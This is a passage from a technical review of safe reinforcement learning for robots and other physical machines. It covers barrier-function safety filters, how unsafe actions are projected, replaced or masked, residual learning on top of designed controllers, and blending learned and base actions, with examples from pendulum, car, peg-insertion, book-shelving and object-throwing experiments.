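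RL-CBF solves this by making past corrections part of the next policy. The correction of −0.2 is kept, so the new proposal is the network's output minus 0.2. If training again lowers the network's output from 0.3 to 0.25, the proposal becomes 0.05. This is safe, so the filter doesn't change it, and the machine moves to 0.95, which means the small change in the network now has a visible effect.

After k rounds of training, the executed action is

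u = network output + sum of earlier corrections + new correction

Computing the middle term exactly would require storing every earlier policy network and solving a quadratic program for each one at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second network to approximate that term. The network's errors do not weaken the safety guarantee, because the filter checks the total afterwards, but they remove the guarantee that limited how far performance could fall from one round to the next.

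In the first test, a simulated pendulum had to balance upright without tilting more than 1 radian. The filter's model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent. Cheng and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, DDPG and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), with and without RL-CBF. With RL-CBF, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, and both algorithms quickly came close to the best possible reward. Both violated the limit severely without it, and they only sometimes found an equally good policy, more slowly.

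The filter also intervened less as training progressed. With the first policy, the pendulum leaned near the edge of the safe range, where the filter held it. The final policy returned the pendulum quickly to upright with no corrections from the filter.

The second test simulated five cars in a row. The algorithm controlled the fourth car's acceleration to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a gap of 2 metres, using a crude model of the car and inaccurate models of the neighbouring drivers. No run with RL-CBF broke this limit, whereas almost all runs without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the filter and ended with a better policy. DDPG never learned to drive well with or without the filter, but the filter kept the car safe. A filter can therefore protect a machine even when learning fails, which neither a penalty nor a residual can guarantee.

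Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, raise three objections to RL-CBF. Linear barriers can describe only regions with flat sides, so a round obstacle needs a polygon around it. The network that stores past corrections only approximates them, and a poor approximation could misdirect learning. The learning algorithm also does not account for the filter when it computes its updates.

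Emam and colleagues' method handles curved barriers and calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one, so that training can account for the filter. In their version of the car task, learning was considerably faster with this method than with a network trained on past corrections. Without either technique, several of ten runs failed to learn a meaningful policy. The methods differed little on a simpler task, in which a wheeled robot avoids round obstacles. They attribute this to how abruptly the filter acts, since it can make the car brake or accelerate sharply but steers the robot smoothly around a circle.

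Training with a filter can also make the policy depend on the obstacles it trained with. The critic learns low values for places near those obstacles, because the filter kept interfering there. Emam and colleagues tested their trained wheeled robots in 200 new layouts. A policy trained with the method just described reached the goal in only 17 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent for one trained without obstacles. They then changed the critic's target to ignore the filter when estimating the value of future steps, and success rose to 63 per cent. The filter stayed active throughout training, so this change did not make training less safe.

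### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Cutting 0.3 to 0.1 is projection, which chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works with hard safety guarantees and distinguishes projection from two other methods, replacement and masking. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the unsafe proposal. In the example, the substitute could be the base controller's −0.45 or a random action from the safe range. Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action.

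Masking is easy when there are only a few possible actions, since the algorithm can remove the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's range to fit inside a safe one, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the motor's range is −1 to 1 and the safe range is −1 to 0.1, the largest safe range with the same centre is −0.1 to 0.1. A proposal of 0.3 becomes 0.03, and the policy can no longer choose −0.9, which would reach the target in one step.

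The comparison of the three methods used two simulated machines, a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which both had to stay near a balanced position. It covered five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three methods kept both machines safe throughout, while the algorithms without a filter still broke the safety rules after converging. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions.

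Exploration may explain part of that result. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the machine tries edge actions far more often than others. An edge action may leave fewer safe actions at the next step. Random replacement spreads the trials over the whole safe range. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small numerical errors could leave the projection optimisation without a solution. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a suitable model-predictive controller.

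Results also depended on what the algorithm stored after the filter intervened. Storing the executed action instead of the proposed one improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, particularly for PPO, which is designed for data from its current policy. Both methods worked best when the algorithm stored the proposed action and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each intervention. With this penalty, the filtered algorithms received more reward than the average of those without a filter.

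### When different proposals have the same effect

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a penalty helps. Most filter methods treat the filter as part of the environment, just as residual methods do with the base controller. But adding a base action of −0.45 turns different residuals into different combined actions, while a projecting filter at x = 0.9 turns proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 all into 0.1.

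Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A perfect critic would assign all three proposals the same value, giving no information about which way to move the policy. An imperfect critic may still have a slope there, which can help by chance.

The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it, as Emam and colleagues do. The critic then scores only executed actions, but the filter can block the learning signal. Its output stays at 0.1 for every proposal above 0.1, so its derivative there is zero, however good the critic is. When an action has several components, the filter removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the edge of the safe range.

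A penalty proportional to the square of the correction restores the signal. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 0.3 and 0.16 for a proposal of 0.5, so the policy moves back towards the safe range.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3 and no remedy for aliasing, treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on every task except the pendulum, and some runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With a remedy, putting the filter inside the policy worked as well or better on all four tasks, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. With A2C, whose critic scores states instead of actions, the two arrangements are mathematically identical.

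The navigation task is a useful check on the results from Krasowski and colleagues because its shortest route passes close to the obstacles. Every remedy slightly lowered A2C's performance on that task. A balancing machine, by contrast, is safest where it earns the most reward, so discouraging interventions also pushes it towards its goal. A penalty for interventions is therefore a good default for balancing, but it can make a policy too conservative when the best action lies at the edge of the safe range.

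### Does a filter lower the best possible performance?

A filter that blocks useful actions limits what the policy can achieve. Oh and colleagues prove that this limitation is avoidable in principle. They call a filter perfect if it intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. In the running example, the filter with η = 1 is perfect, but the filter with η = 0.5 also blocks some safe actions, such as 0.08 at x = 0.9.

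With a perfect filter, the best policy an algorithm can learn earns the same long-run return as the best policy that never breaks the rule. The filter has to stay in place after training. The theorem gives little indication of how fast an algorithm will find that policy.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled square, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside the walls. They compared filtered SAC with two forms of direct learning: ordinary SAC, where a violation ended the episode and the policy lost all later rewards, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works with a cost budget.

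One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state, such as a stop. It had no violations in five runs of either task. Another filter, which needed less computation, used a learned estimate of safety. It let some violations through, but fewer than either form of direct learning. CPO had the most violations in the goal task, and ordinary SAC had the most in the circle task. Both filtered policies achieved returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and a higher final return, probably because it kept the car from wasting trials on the walls.

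This is strong evidence for filters where a reliable simulator exists. On a real car, the filter would have to use an imperfect model to predict the car's motion, so the figure could rise slightly above zero.

None of these benchmarks includes a residual. The closest comparison is Bolychev and colleagues' simulation of an underwater vehicle, in which the residual avoided the contaminated zone no better than a policy trained from scratch. The controller was not designed to take the zone into account, and a residual gets from its controller only the safety behavior already built into it.

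### The case for learning safety directly

Learning a safe action directly requires neither a working controller nor a model. Krasowski and colleagues accept that methods with hard guarantees do not apply when no available model covers the safety-relevant behaviour. They consider learned constraints useful where an unsafe action does no major damage.

Filters also become harder to build as machines become more complicated. One exact method finds the largest safe region using a grid of states, but Oh and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables, and a humanoid robot has many more. Learned approximations scale further but lose the strict guarantee.

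Another objection, made in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), is that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn the rule itself, so the robot needs the filter for as long as it runs. On a humanoid, the filter would have to work with little computing time and noisy estimates of the robot's position. It may also block so much exploration that the robot never discovers efficient ways to move.

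Yang and colleagues use a filter only during training in simulation. It corrects each unsafe action, and an extra reward term trains the policy to propose actions that need no correction. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot and a direct formula instead of an optimisation, which keeps training fast. Running the trained policy without the filter, a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail.

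Removing the filter answers the objection about dependence but gives up the guarantee, because nothing then checks the policy's actions in situations that training did not cover. The pendulum in RL-CBF also ended up needing no corrections, but Cheng and colleagues kept the filter in the controller, where it could act if a disturbance arrived. The humanoid method still requires someone to design a barrier function, even though the finished machine runs without the filter.

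Direct learning also relies on a reward, which can describe safety badly. Krasowski and colleagues list policies that exploit an oversight in the reward, fail in unfamiliar states, or act safely but ignore the task. A filter's model can be much simpler than the real machine, provided that its margins cover everything the machine might do. Oh and colleagues add that one filter can serve any number of tasks on the same machine, as long as the forbidden states stay the same.

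Filters can also fail. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes two open problems for barrier filters. The first is feasibility, because the machine may reach a state where no available action satisfies the condition. The second is deadlock, where a robot can stop safely in front of an obstacle and never get round it to its goal.

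### Combining the designs

A filter can check the sum of a base action and a residual. In the running example at x = 0.9, adding a residual of 0.6 to the base action of −0.45 gives 0.15, which the filter cuts to 0.1. The filter therefore intervenes only when the residual exceeds 0.55, whereas with direct learning it intervenes whenever the policy chooses more than 0.1. Fewer interventions also mean less action aliasing, so the residual policy gets a clearer signal. The filter alone does not preserve the base controller's stability, since it may stop the machine short of its target. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) proposes adding a learned correction to the autopilot of a fixed-wing drone and filtering risky commands.

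Constrained reinforcement learning can also train a residual. The residual decision process is an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm can add a cost and a multiplier to it without changing the base controller. The cost should depend on what the machine does, not on the residual alone, because even a small residual can push the machine over the limit.

Kalaria and colleagues combined constrained learning with a barrier filter on a real racing car about a tenth of normal size. The "residual" in their title is a learned correction to the filter's model, not to the action. A disturbance observer estimated the remaining error. The car had to drive back and forth between two points in a walled square 4.2 metres across, with a hazard in the middle. In simulation, it learned to reach the points and avoid the walls. It then continued training on the real track, where it also had to avoid the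 hazard.

| Filter | Average violations | Average time between points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| With learned model correction | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| With disturbance observer | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| With both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

The filter made the car safer and faster. Most of the improvement came from using a filter with some compensation for model errors, and the last two rows differ only slightly. Even the best version averaged about two violations, although in theory none can occur when the error estimates are within their assumed bounds.

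## When does the designed controller limit what can be learned?

A base controller reduces the data needed for training by keeping the machine near its target while the residual is still learning. But when the best behaviour lies elsewhere, the controller may keep trials away from it or cancel the corrections that lead there.

### Exploring too close to the controller

*Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on tuning engine control units, lists as an advantage that exploration always stays near a proven controller. The running example shows that this can also keep the algorithm from finding a reward. With d = 0 and the same exploration noise as before, x has a standard deviation of about 0.12 around 0. If the machine earns a reward only when x is at least 1, which is more than eight standard deviations away, the algorithm in practice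 never finds it. Without the controller, x is at least 1 after 100 steps in about 16 per cent of trials.

Adding noise helps only up to a point. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) varied the noise in an assembly task and found that too much made trials fail before earning any reward, while too little made the policy miss better solutions. The base also affects how much noise a task can tolerate. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) compared two imitation policies with similar initial success rates. One failed much more often once training added exploration noise, and its success rate fell to zero when the starting positions varied more. A base's success rate without noise therefore poorly predicts whether a residual can learn on top of it.

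### What a residual bound costs

Holding x = 1 in the running example requires a constant residual of 0.5, because the base controller outputs −0.5 there. With d = 0, a constant residual r brings the system to rest at x = 2r, so a residual bounded at 0.1 can hold x no higher than 0.2, however long training lasts.

In *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on simulated electricity networks. Their base controller used an inaccurate network model to choose settings for the network's inverters, and a learned residual corrected those settings. They tried residual ranges from 10 to 100 per cent of the width of the full action range. The reward peaked at 60 per cent in the networks with 33 and 69 nodes, and at 30 per cent in the network with 118 nodes.

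Liu and colleagues explain that a narrow range excludes the best action, while a wide one makes learning harder. The critic's error did grow with the range. Each action in this task affects only the immediate reward, so instability and trials that ended early cannot have caused the decline at wide ranges.

Part of the benefit in the experiment also came from the bound. In the three networks, a residual with the full range closed 28, 15 and 55 per cent of the gap between learning from scratch and the best possible reward. Halving the range closed a further 16, 34 and 20 per cent of that gap. A bound can therefore improve the result even where safety doesn't require one, provided it is wide enough.

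Choosing the width in advance is difficult, so Liu and colleagues also tried stacking residuals. They froze the trained residual, treated the base plus that residual as a new base, and trained another residual with a range of 20 per cent. This closed about 80 per cent of the gap in all three networks, and it helped whether the original range was too narrow or too wide. They recommend two or three rounds, which suits a base close to the best action. In the running example, each extra residual with a bound of 0.1 moves the resting point by at most 0.2, so reaching x = 1 would take five. Any safety argument would then have to use the sum of the bounds, 0.5.

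*Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) proposes tying the bound to the base controller's output instead, with a stability proof for a broad class of motion systems. Suppose the residual in the running example can be at most 80 per cent as large as the base action. Then |r| ≤ 0.4|x|, and with d = 0 the error shrinks by at least 10 per cent a step. But the machine then cannot rest anywhere except 0, since holding x = 1 would take a residual as large as the base action. If the push of 0.2 returns, the residual can reduce the resting error from 0.4 to 0.22 but cannot remove it, because the bound shrinks with the error.

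*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) also restricts the correction's direction, suppressing any correction that opposes the base controller. This suits its purpose of helping a machine that develops a fault after training, when the base still has the right goal. In the running example, such a residual could cancel a push but could never hold the machine at 1.

The stability limit that Kim and colleagues had to relax was tight partly because it assumes the policy pushes in the worst possible direction, although training drives the policy towards the opposite direction.

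An engineer can check whether a bound is too tight by counting how often the policy comes close to it at each joint, as *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) suggests for a cable-driven rehabilitation robot. A policy that is nearly always at its bound may need a looser one. It may also have a bad critic, since TD3 produced extreme corrections in the connector experiments even where the base controller needed none.

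### When the motor is already at its limit

Suppose the motor in the running example can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. At x = 1 the base controller already outputs −0.5, so residuals of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 all move the machine to x = 0.5. This is the same aliasing that safety filters cause, and the algorithm cannot learn from these trials which residual is best.

A residual that opposes the base action must cancel it before it can move the motor the other way. If the motor's range is −1 to 1 and the base action is −1, reaching +1 takes a residual of 2. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier work therefore made the residual range twice as wide as the original range, which makes the search harder. They chose a narrower range and treated the clipping of the summed base action and residual as part of the environment.

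The machine can also fail to deliver a torque that is within the limits. In the simulation of the rehabilitation robot, the method for converting torques into cable forces sometimes falls back to zero force. The torque the robot receives may then differ from the sum of the controller's and the residual's outputs.

### When the controller cancels the correction

A feedback controller treats any departure from its target as an error, even one that the learned policy's residual is meant to produce. At x = 1, for example, the controller outputs −0.5, which cancels a residual of 0.5 and leaves the motor with a command of zero. If the residual stops, x falls to 0.03 within five steps.

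An integral term makes this opposition grow. If the controller also subtracts 0.1 times the sum of past errors, holding x = 1 takes a residual of 0.5 at first, 0.6 one step later and 1.0 after five steps. The required residual keeps growing, so no bounded residual can hold x = 1 indefinitely. A constant residual has no lasting effect, because the integral term grows until it cancels the residual.

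A policy that observes only x cannot learn this changing residual, because x is 1 throughout. It could if it also observed the running total of errors, but the integral term would still oppose the learned correction. A designer could instead leave the integral term out of the base controller and add a similar term to the learned part. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) describes a way to add such a term for actor-critic algorithms in general.

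Ranjbar, Vien and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Feedback Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Uncertainty*, studied the opposition between the controller and the learned policy in a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. They used an impedance controller, which moves the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards its target. The controller updated the joint torques 1,000 times a second, while the policy issued 40 corrections a second, so the controller could respond about 25 times before the next correction arrived.

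In one simulated test, the arm had to move the peg above a hole whose position was uncertain by 1.6 centimetres. A policy with a camera corrected the controller's torques. When Ranjbar and colleagues let the controller run alone for a short time at the end of the movement, the success rate fell. It fell further when the controller ran alone for 100 milliseconds than for 50.

The program that sequenced the robot's movements could also block a useful correction. In a stricter version of the test, the program reported an error if the arm was not at the position the controller had commanded, even if the residual had moved the peg to the hole's actual location.

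### Correcting the controller's inputs, targets or gains

Ranjbar and colleagues' remedy, residual feedback learning, adds the correction to the controller's measurement instead of its output. In the running example, the control becomes

u = −0.5(x + o)

where o is the learned change to the measurement. If o = −1, the controller receives a value of 0 when the machine is at 1. It outputs 0, and the machine stays there. This has the same effect as moving the controller's target to 1, and neither method needs a force to oppose the controller.

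For this controller, subtracting 1 from the measured position has the same effect as adding 0.5 to the action, because −0.5(x − 1) equals −0.5x + 0.5. The two methods have different effects in a more complicated controller. An integral term would add up x − 1, which is zero at the new resting point, so it would stop growing there. The sequencing program would also receive the altered position and move on to the next stage. But a controller with a built-in position limit would check the altered value too, so a designer should give safety checks the true measurement.

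In simulation, Ranjbar and colleagues compared the methods on a peg 25 millimetres wide and a hole 25.8 millimetres wide, with 40 training runs per method. The policy had no camera and relied on contact forces and the arm's position. When the hole's position was uncertain, altering the measurement worked best, because the peg had to travel some distance from where the controller was holding it. When the hole's tilt was uncertain, adding torques worked best, because a jammed peg has to be shaken rapidly and the controller smooths out rapid changes in its inputs. When position and tilt were both uncertain, a hybrid policy that combined the two methods worked best.

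The hybrid also needed a training schedule that made the task harder as the policy improved, because the policy rarely received any reward without one. On a real arm, the hybrid trained for 12 hours and then succeeded in 23 of 25 trials in which the hole's tilt varied with a standard deviation of about 4.6 degrees. Ranjbar and colleagues tested only the hybrid on the real arm, so the evidence that it works better than adding torques comes from simulation.

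Other methods correct the target itself. *Elastra* (2026), which introduces a simulator for elastic bodies, demonstrates a residual that changes the target angles of a robot's joints by a bounded amount. The original joint controller then turns the corrected targets into torques, so it helps carry out the correction. However, the frozen policy that sets the original targets still observes the robot's state and may respond to the change at the next step. The correction to the cable-load controller by Wang and colleagues also changes an internal target, in this case a velocity.

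Learning the controller's gains is a more restricted option. In the running example, no stable gain removes the offset caused by the push, and when d = 0 none can hold the machine at 1. Learning gains is appropriate when the controller has the right target but should respond more strongly in some situations than in others. Researchers can also combine gain learning with a learned correction. *Residual Robot Learning for Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) describes earlier work in which a robot learned small changes in pose as well as the gains of its impedance controller.

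*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* uses learned gains to handle friction that depends on recent motion. A policy that receives only the current joint angles and speeds cannot determine the state of the friction, so training cannot reduce its tracking error below a certain minimum. The paper's policy therefore uses a short history of the motion to set the gains.

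On a two-joint arm, a network with one attention layer, which weighs different moments in the history, reduced tracking error by 12 to 19 percentage points more than a deeper network did when the friction's memory was short or about as long as the history. When the friction's memory was longer, the advantage disappeared, and in four of ten training runs the policy either diverged or stopped adapting to the arm's load. Both networks set gains, so the comparison does not test whether learning to set gains is better than adding torques. Using a history does not guarantee success either, since two recurrent networks did worse than a small network without memory.

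### Blending the base with a learned policy

A residual leaves the base controller at full strength. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, instead take a weighted average of the base action and a complete action from a learned policy:

u = [1/(1+w)] × learned action + [w/(1+w)] × base action

Here w is the weight on the base controller. At w = 0 the learned policy acts alone, and as w grows the mixture approaches the base controller's action. The mixture minimises the sum of the squared distance to the learned action and w times the squared distance to the base action, which is why the method is called control regularisation.

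The motivation for mixing is that deep reinforcement learning can produce very different policies in training runs that differ only in their random numbers. Mixing multiplies the learned action by 1/(1+w), so it multiplies the action's variance across runs by 1/(1+w)². However, it also introduces bias, meaning that the mixture may not reach the best policy. Cheng and colleagues prove that, once learning has converged, the bias is at most w/(1+w) times the base controller's distance from the best policy.

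In the running example with d = 0.2, the best control is u = −x − 0.2, which brings the error to 0 in one step. Suppose the learned policy has found exactly this rule, and the designer then mixes it with the base:

| Weight w | Learned share | Variance multiplied by | Limit on bias, as a share of the base's distance | Resting error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.13 |
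| 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 0.24 |

At x = 0, for instance, the best action is −0.2 and the base action is 0, an error of 0.2. The mixture outputs −0.1 with w = 1, which leaves half of that error, and −0.05 with w = 3, which leaves three quarters of it.

The bias limit assumes that the base does not influence what the learned policy converges to. When an algorithm trains the mixture, the learned policy can compensate for the base. With w = 3, a learned rule of −2.5x − 0.8 makes the mixture equal to the best control. This works only if the learned policy can produce large enough actions. With d = 0, holding x = 1 at w = 3 requires a learned action of 1.5. If the learned policy can output at most 1, the mixture cannot hold the machine beyond x = 0.67.

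Both results concern the policy, not the reward. A small change in an action can greatly reduce the reward near a wall and have no effect on it elsewhere. Low variance is not valuable in itself, since a base controller with no learning has zero variance.

Ideally, w would be large where the learned policy is unreliable and small where it is good. Cheng and colleagues adjust it at every step with

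w = w_max (1 − e^(−C|δ|))

where δ measures how far the critic's last prediction was from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The designer chooses w_max and C. With w_max = 3 and C = 1, a prediction error of 0.5 gives w = 1.2, and an error of 2 gives w = 2.6. An accurate critic brings w close to zero. This is only a rough measure of confidence, since a critic can agree with itself and still be wrong.

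Their stability theorem treats the learned policy as a disturbance to a robust base controller. It shows that the state enters a zone around the target and stays there if the base can stabilise the system and there are known limits on the model's errors and on how far the learned policy departs from the base. In the running example with d = 0, if the learned action differs from the base action by at most 1, x ends up within 2/(1+w) of the target, which is 1 for w = 1 and 0.5 for w = 3. If the best path lies outside this zone, the policy cannot learn it.

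Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: balancing a pole on a simulated cart, controlling the fourth of five cars using data recorded on a public road, and driving in a racing simulator. For the cart, they designed the base controller from a model with errors of about 60 per cent in mass and length. In all three tasks, DDPG with a suitable weight got more reward than DDPG alone or the base controller, with less variation between runs. The best fixed weights were about 4 for the cart and 5 for the five-car task, so the base controller supplied at least 80 per cent of the action. In the racing simulator, the adaptive weight did best.

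The theorem allows a large bias at such high weights, but it compares the mixture with a converged policy, and Cheng and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning often does not converge. The algorithm had to search too many policies with too little data when the weight was low, and it could hardly improve on the base when the weight was very high. Starting the learned policy as a copy of the base and then training it freely worked less well on the cart, so the benefit came from keeping the base in place during learning.

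### Fading out the controller, or starting without it

If the base starts to limit the policy, an engineer can reduce the base's share as the learned policy improves. This has to happen during training. The compensating rule above, −2.5x − 0.8, is perfect in the mixture with w = 3. If the engineer removes the base without retraining, the system becomes x(t+1) = −1.5x(t) − 0.6, and its distance from the resting point grows by 50 per cent a step. An ordinary residual has a similar problem. A residual of −0.2 cancels the push, but without the base the machine stays wherever it is.

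Bolychev and colleagues' method, which trains the learned policy to take over completely, reached the goal in the treasure task more often than the residual did. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the base but chooses between its action and the learned policy's instead of adding them. At each step, a critic scores both actions and the robot executes the higher-scoring one. With the same base policies, this did better than a residual, although the residual still did well compared with other methods. Choosing between complete actions means the robot can avoid the base's action where it is unhelpful, but it also removes any limit on how far the robot can depart from the base.

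Learning from scratch makes most sense when simulated trials take little compute, crashes do no harm and the reward guides the policy well from the start. Silver and colleagues' pushing tasks met these conditions, and the policy trained from scratch ended up as good as the residual policy. Learning from scratch also avoids running a slow controller at every training step.

The base controller may also perform too poorly to help. Ma and colleagues describe residual learning as local refinement around a base that already works, and Cheng and colleagues leave open how bad a base can be and still help. A wrong sign is enough to make it harmful. If the controller in the running example were u = +0.5x, exploration noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would spread x over hundreds of units within 20 steps, compared with about 0.45 with no controller. The residual would have to cancel the base before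 it could learn anything about the task.

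## Where is it used in robots?

Besides the block and connector tasks, researchers have applied residuals to robots that shelve books, throw objects or walk. The base in these cases is a designed controller or planner, or a path fitted to a few human demonstrations.

### Pushing a book into a gap

When a robot pushes a book the last few centimetres onto a shelf, the book can catch on its neighbour and jam if it is slightly off-centre or turned. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion*, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026) divided this final movement between a designed controller and a learned policy.

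The controller compares the book's position and angles with those of the gap and corrects the differences. It moves the book forward only while the alignment is good enough. The learned policy has six outputs. Five of them correct the controller's movement at each step, by at most 2 millimetres forwards or backwards, 1 millimetre sideways and 1.5 millimetres vertically, and by about a third of a degree in two rotations. The sixth triggers the release, so the timing of the release depends on the learned policy alone. A short script then opens the gripper, backs it away and closes it. Finally, the controller and the learned policy together push the book the rest of the way in.

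Liu and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 256 simulated arms at once. The policy received 12 numbers describing the book, the gap and the gripper, but no images or force readings. With 3 millimetres of sideways clearance, the controller alone succeeded in 27 per cent of 2,000 simulated starting conditions. The controller and policy together succeeded in 93 per cent, averaged over three training runs. PPO without the controller never succeeded in any of its three runs. It had to learn the whole sequence of inserting, releasing and pushing, using the same observations and training setup as the residual policy. A reward or training schedule designed for learning from scratch might have worked better.

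The success rate depended heavily on the clearance. It was about 98 per cent at 4 to 5 millimetres, 54 per cent at 2 millimetres, and 9 per cent at 1 millimetre. Larger errors in the starting position reduced it much less. When the range of errors was one and a half times that used in training, the combined policy succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

The test on a real robot used a different arm, an xArm7, without further training. Liu and colleagues tried each of 30 starting conditions once with the controller alone and once with the learned policy added. The controller succeeded 8 times and the combination 19 times. Only the combination succeeded in 13 conditions, and only the controller did in 2. If the two were equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. In the tightest of three shelf arrangements, the learned policy raised successes only from 1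 in 10 to 3 in 10.

The version of the policy that ran on the real arm had succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time in simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the neighbouring books, which the simulator holds fixed. On a real shelf, a light touch can shift or turn these books and narrow the gap while the robot is still pushing. The robot also calculates the book's position from the gripper's position, so it cannot detect the book slipping in its grasp. The experiment covers one book and one shelf, and it doesn't separate the effects of the position corrections and the learned release.

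*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) also moves a policy from simulation to a real arm without retraining, in this case a camera-guided one. The base controller is proportional-integral and relies on an inaccurate model of the arm's geometry. A residual trained with SAC in a simulated copy of the robot corrects the speeds of the arm's six joints.

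### Correcting a demonstrated movement

Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to program. A movement primitive is a compact mathematical description of a trajectory, which a computer can fit to a handful of demonstrations. A probabilistic movement primitive stores the average path and how much the demonstrations vary at each point along it. It produces a suitable path from a new starting position.

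In *Adapting Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives with Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Carvalho, Koert and colleagues used movement primitives as the base controller for fitting together puzzle-game blocks with a tolerance of about 3 millimetres. A person moved the block by hand five times while a motion-capture system recorded it. A Franka Panda arm then had to reproduce the movement, using an impedance controller with a weak "spring" so that collisions would do little harm. The weak spring also made the arm follow the path inaccurately, and the base controller alone could not insert the block.

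The residual, trained with SAC on the real arm, changes the impedance controller's target position and orientation, so the controller does not resist the correction. The orientation correction is necessary because the block fits only one way round. The method adds position corrections to the target, but it combines rotations by multiplying quaternions, which represent orientation with four numbers, because rotations in three dimensions cannot simply be added.

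Carvalho and colleagues also switched the residual on only where the variation between demonstrations fell below a threshold. The five demonstrations differed widely at the start and converged near the slot. Precision matters little where the demonstrations differ, so exploring there wastes trials.

They compared this rule with two alternatives, using five training runs per method and about eight minutes of robot motion per run. A residual that was always active also improved on the base, but small deviations early in the movement could accumulate until the block jammed. The other method switched the base off near the slot and let the learned policy act alone. Its reward rose slowly, but it never completed an insertion. This was the experiment's closest test of pure learning, though it covered only the last part of the movement. With so few runs, the results are better evidence that the robot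 can learn the correction than of how reliable the finished policy is.

Reinforcement learning could instead adjust the primitive itself. Carvalho and colleagues cite earlier work on a different kind of movement primitive, where adding a residual worked better than tuning the primitive's parameters. That work switched the residual on at a fixed time, 3.9 seconds into the movement, which is simpler but requires someone to know when precision starts to matter.

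### Throwing objects into boxes

A robot arm can place objects beyond its reach by throwing them. In *TossingBot*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019) built an arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin and throws them into a chosen box. A physics formula gives the release speed, and a neural network adds a correction to it.

The robot always throws upwards at 45 degrees, so the horizontal and vertical speeds are equal and only one number remains to be chosen. For a box at distance D and at the same height as the gripper, the formula for the horizontal speed reduces to

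v = √(gD/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A box 1 metre away needs 2.21 metres per second.

The formula treats the object as a point held at its centre of mass and ignores air resistance. A ping-pong ball slows in flight and falls short. A screwdriver gripped near its tip swings outwards as the arm moves and leaves faster than the gripper. If it leaves 10 per cent faster, it lands at 1.21 metres, because distance grows with the square of speed. The right command is 2.21/1.1 = 2.01 metres per second, a residual of −0.20.

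The network predicts the speed correction from a colour and depth image of the bin, because calculating it from mechanics would require the object's mass distribution, friction and drag, which the robot does not know. It predicts a correction and a chance of success for each possible grip, so the same screwdriver can get different corrections at the handle and at the tip. The network also receives the speed from the formula, because a grip that is good enough for a short throw may not suit a long one.

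The robot learns by trial and error, but the training uses supervised learning rather than the usual reinforcement learning. The landing position gives both the direction and the size of the error. A reward would only score the throw, and the algorithm would need further throws to find out whether to increase or reduce the speed. Suppose the robot throws at 2.21 metres per second and the screwdriver lands at 1.21 metres. The formula would have used 2.43 for a box at that distance, so the correct residual for that throw was 2.21 − 2.43 = −0.22. The network can learn from this number directly. Each throw is also a single decision with an immediate result, so no critic is needed. The network learns to choose grips from the same throws, with a grip counted as successful only if the throw that followed was accurate.

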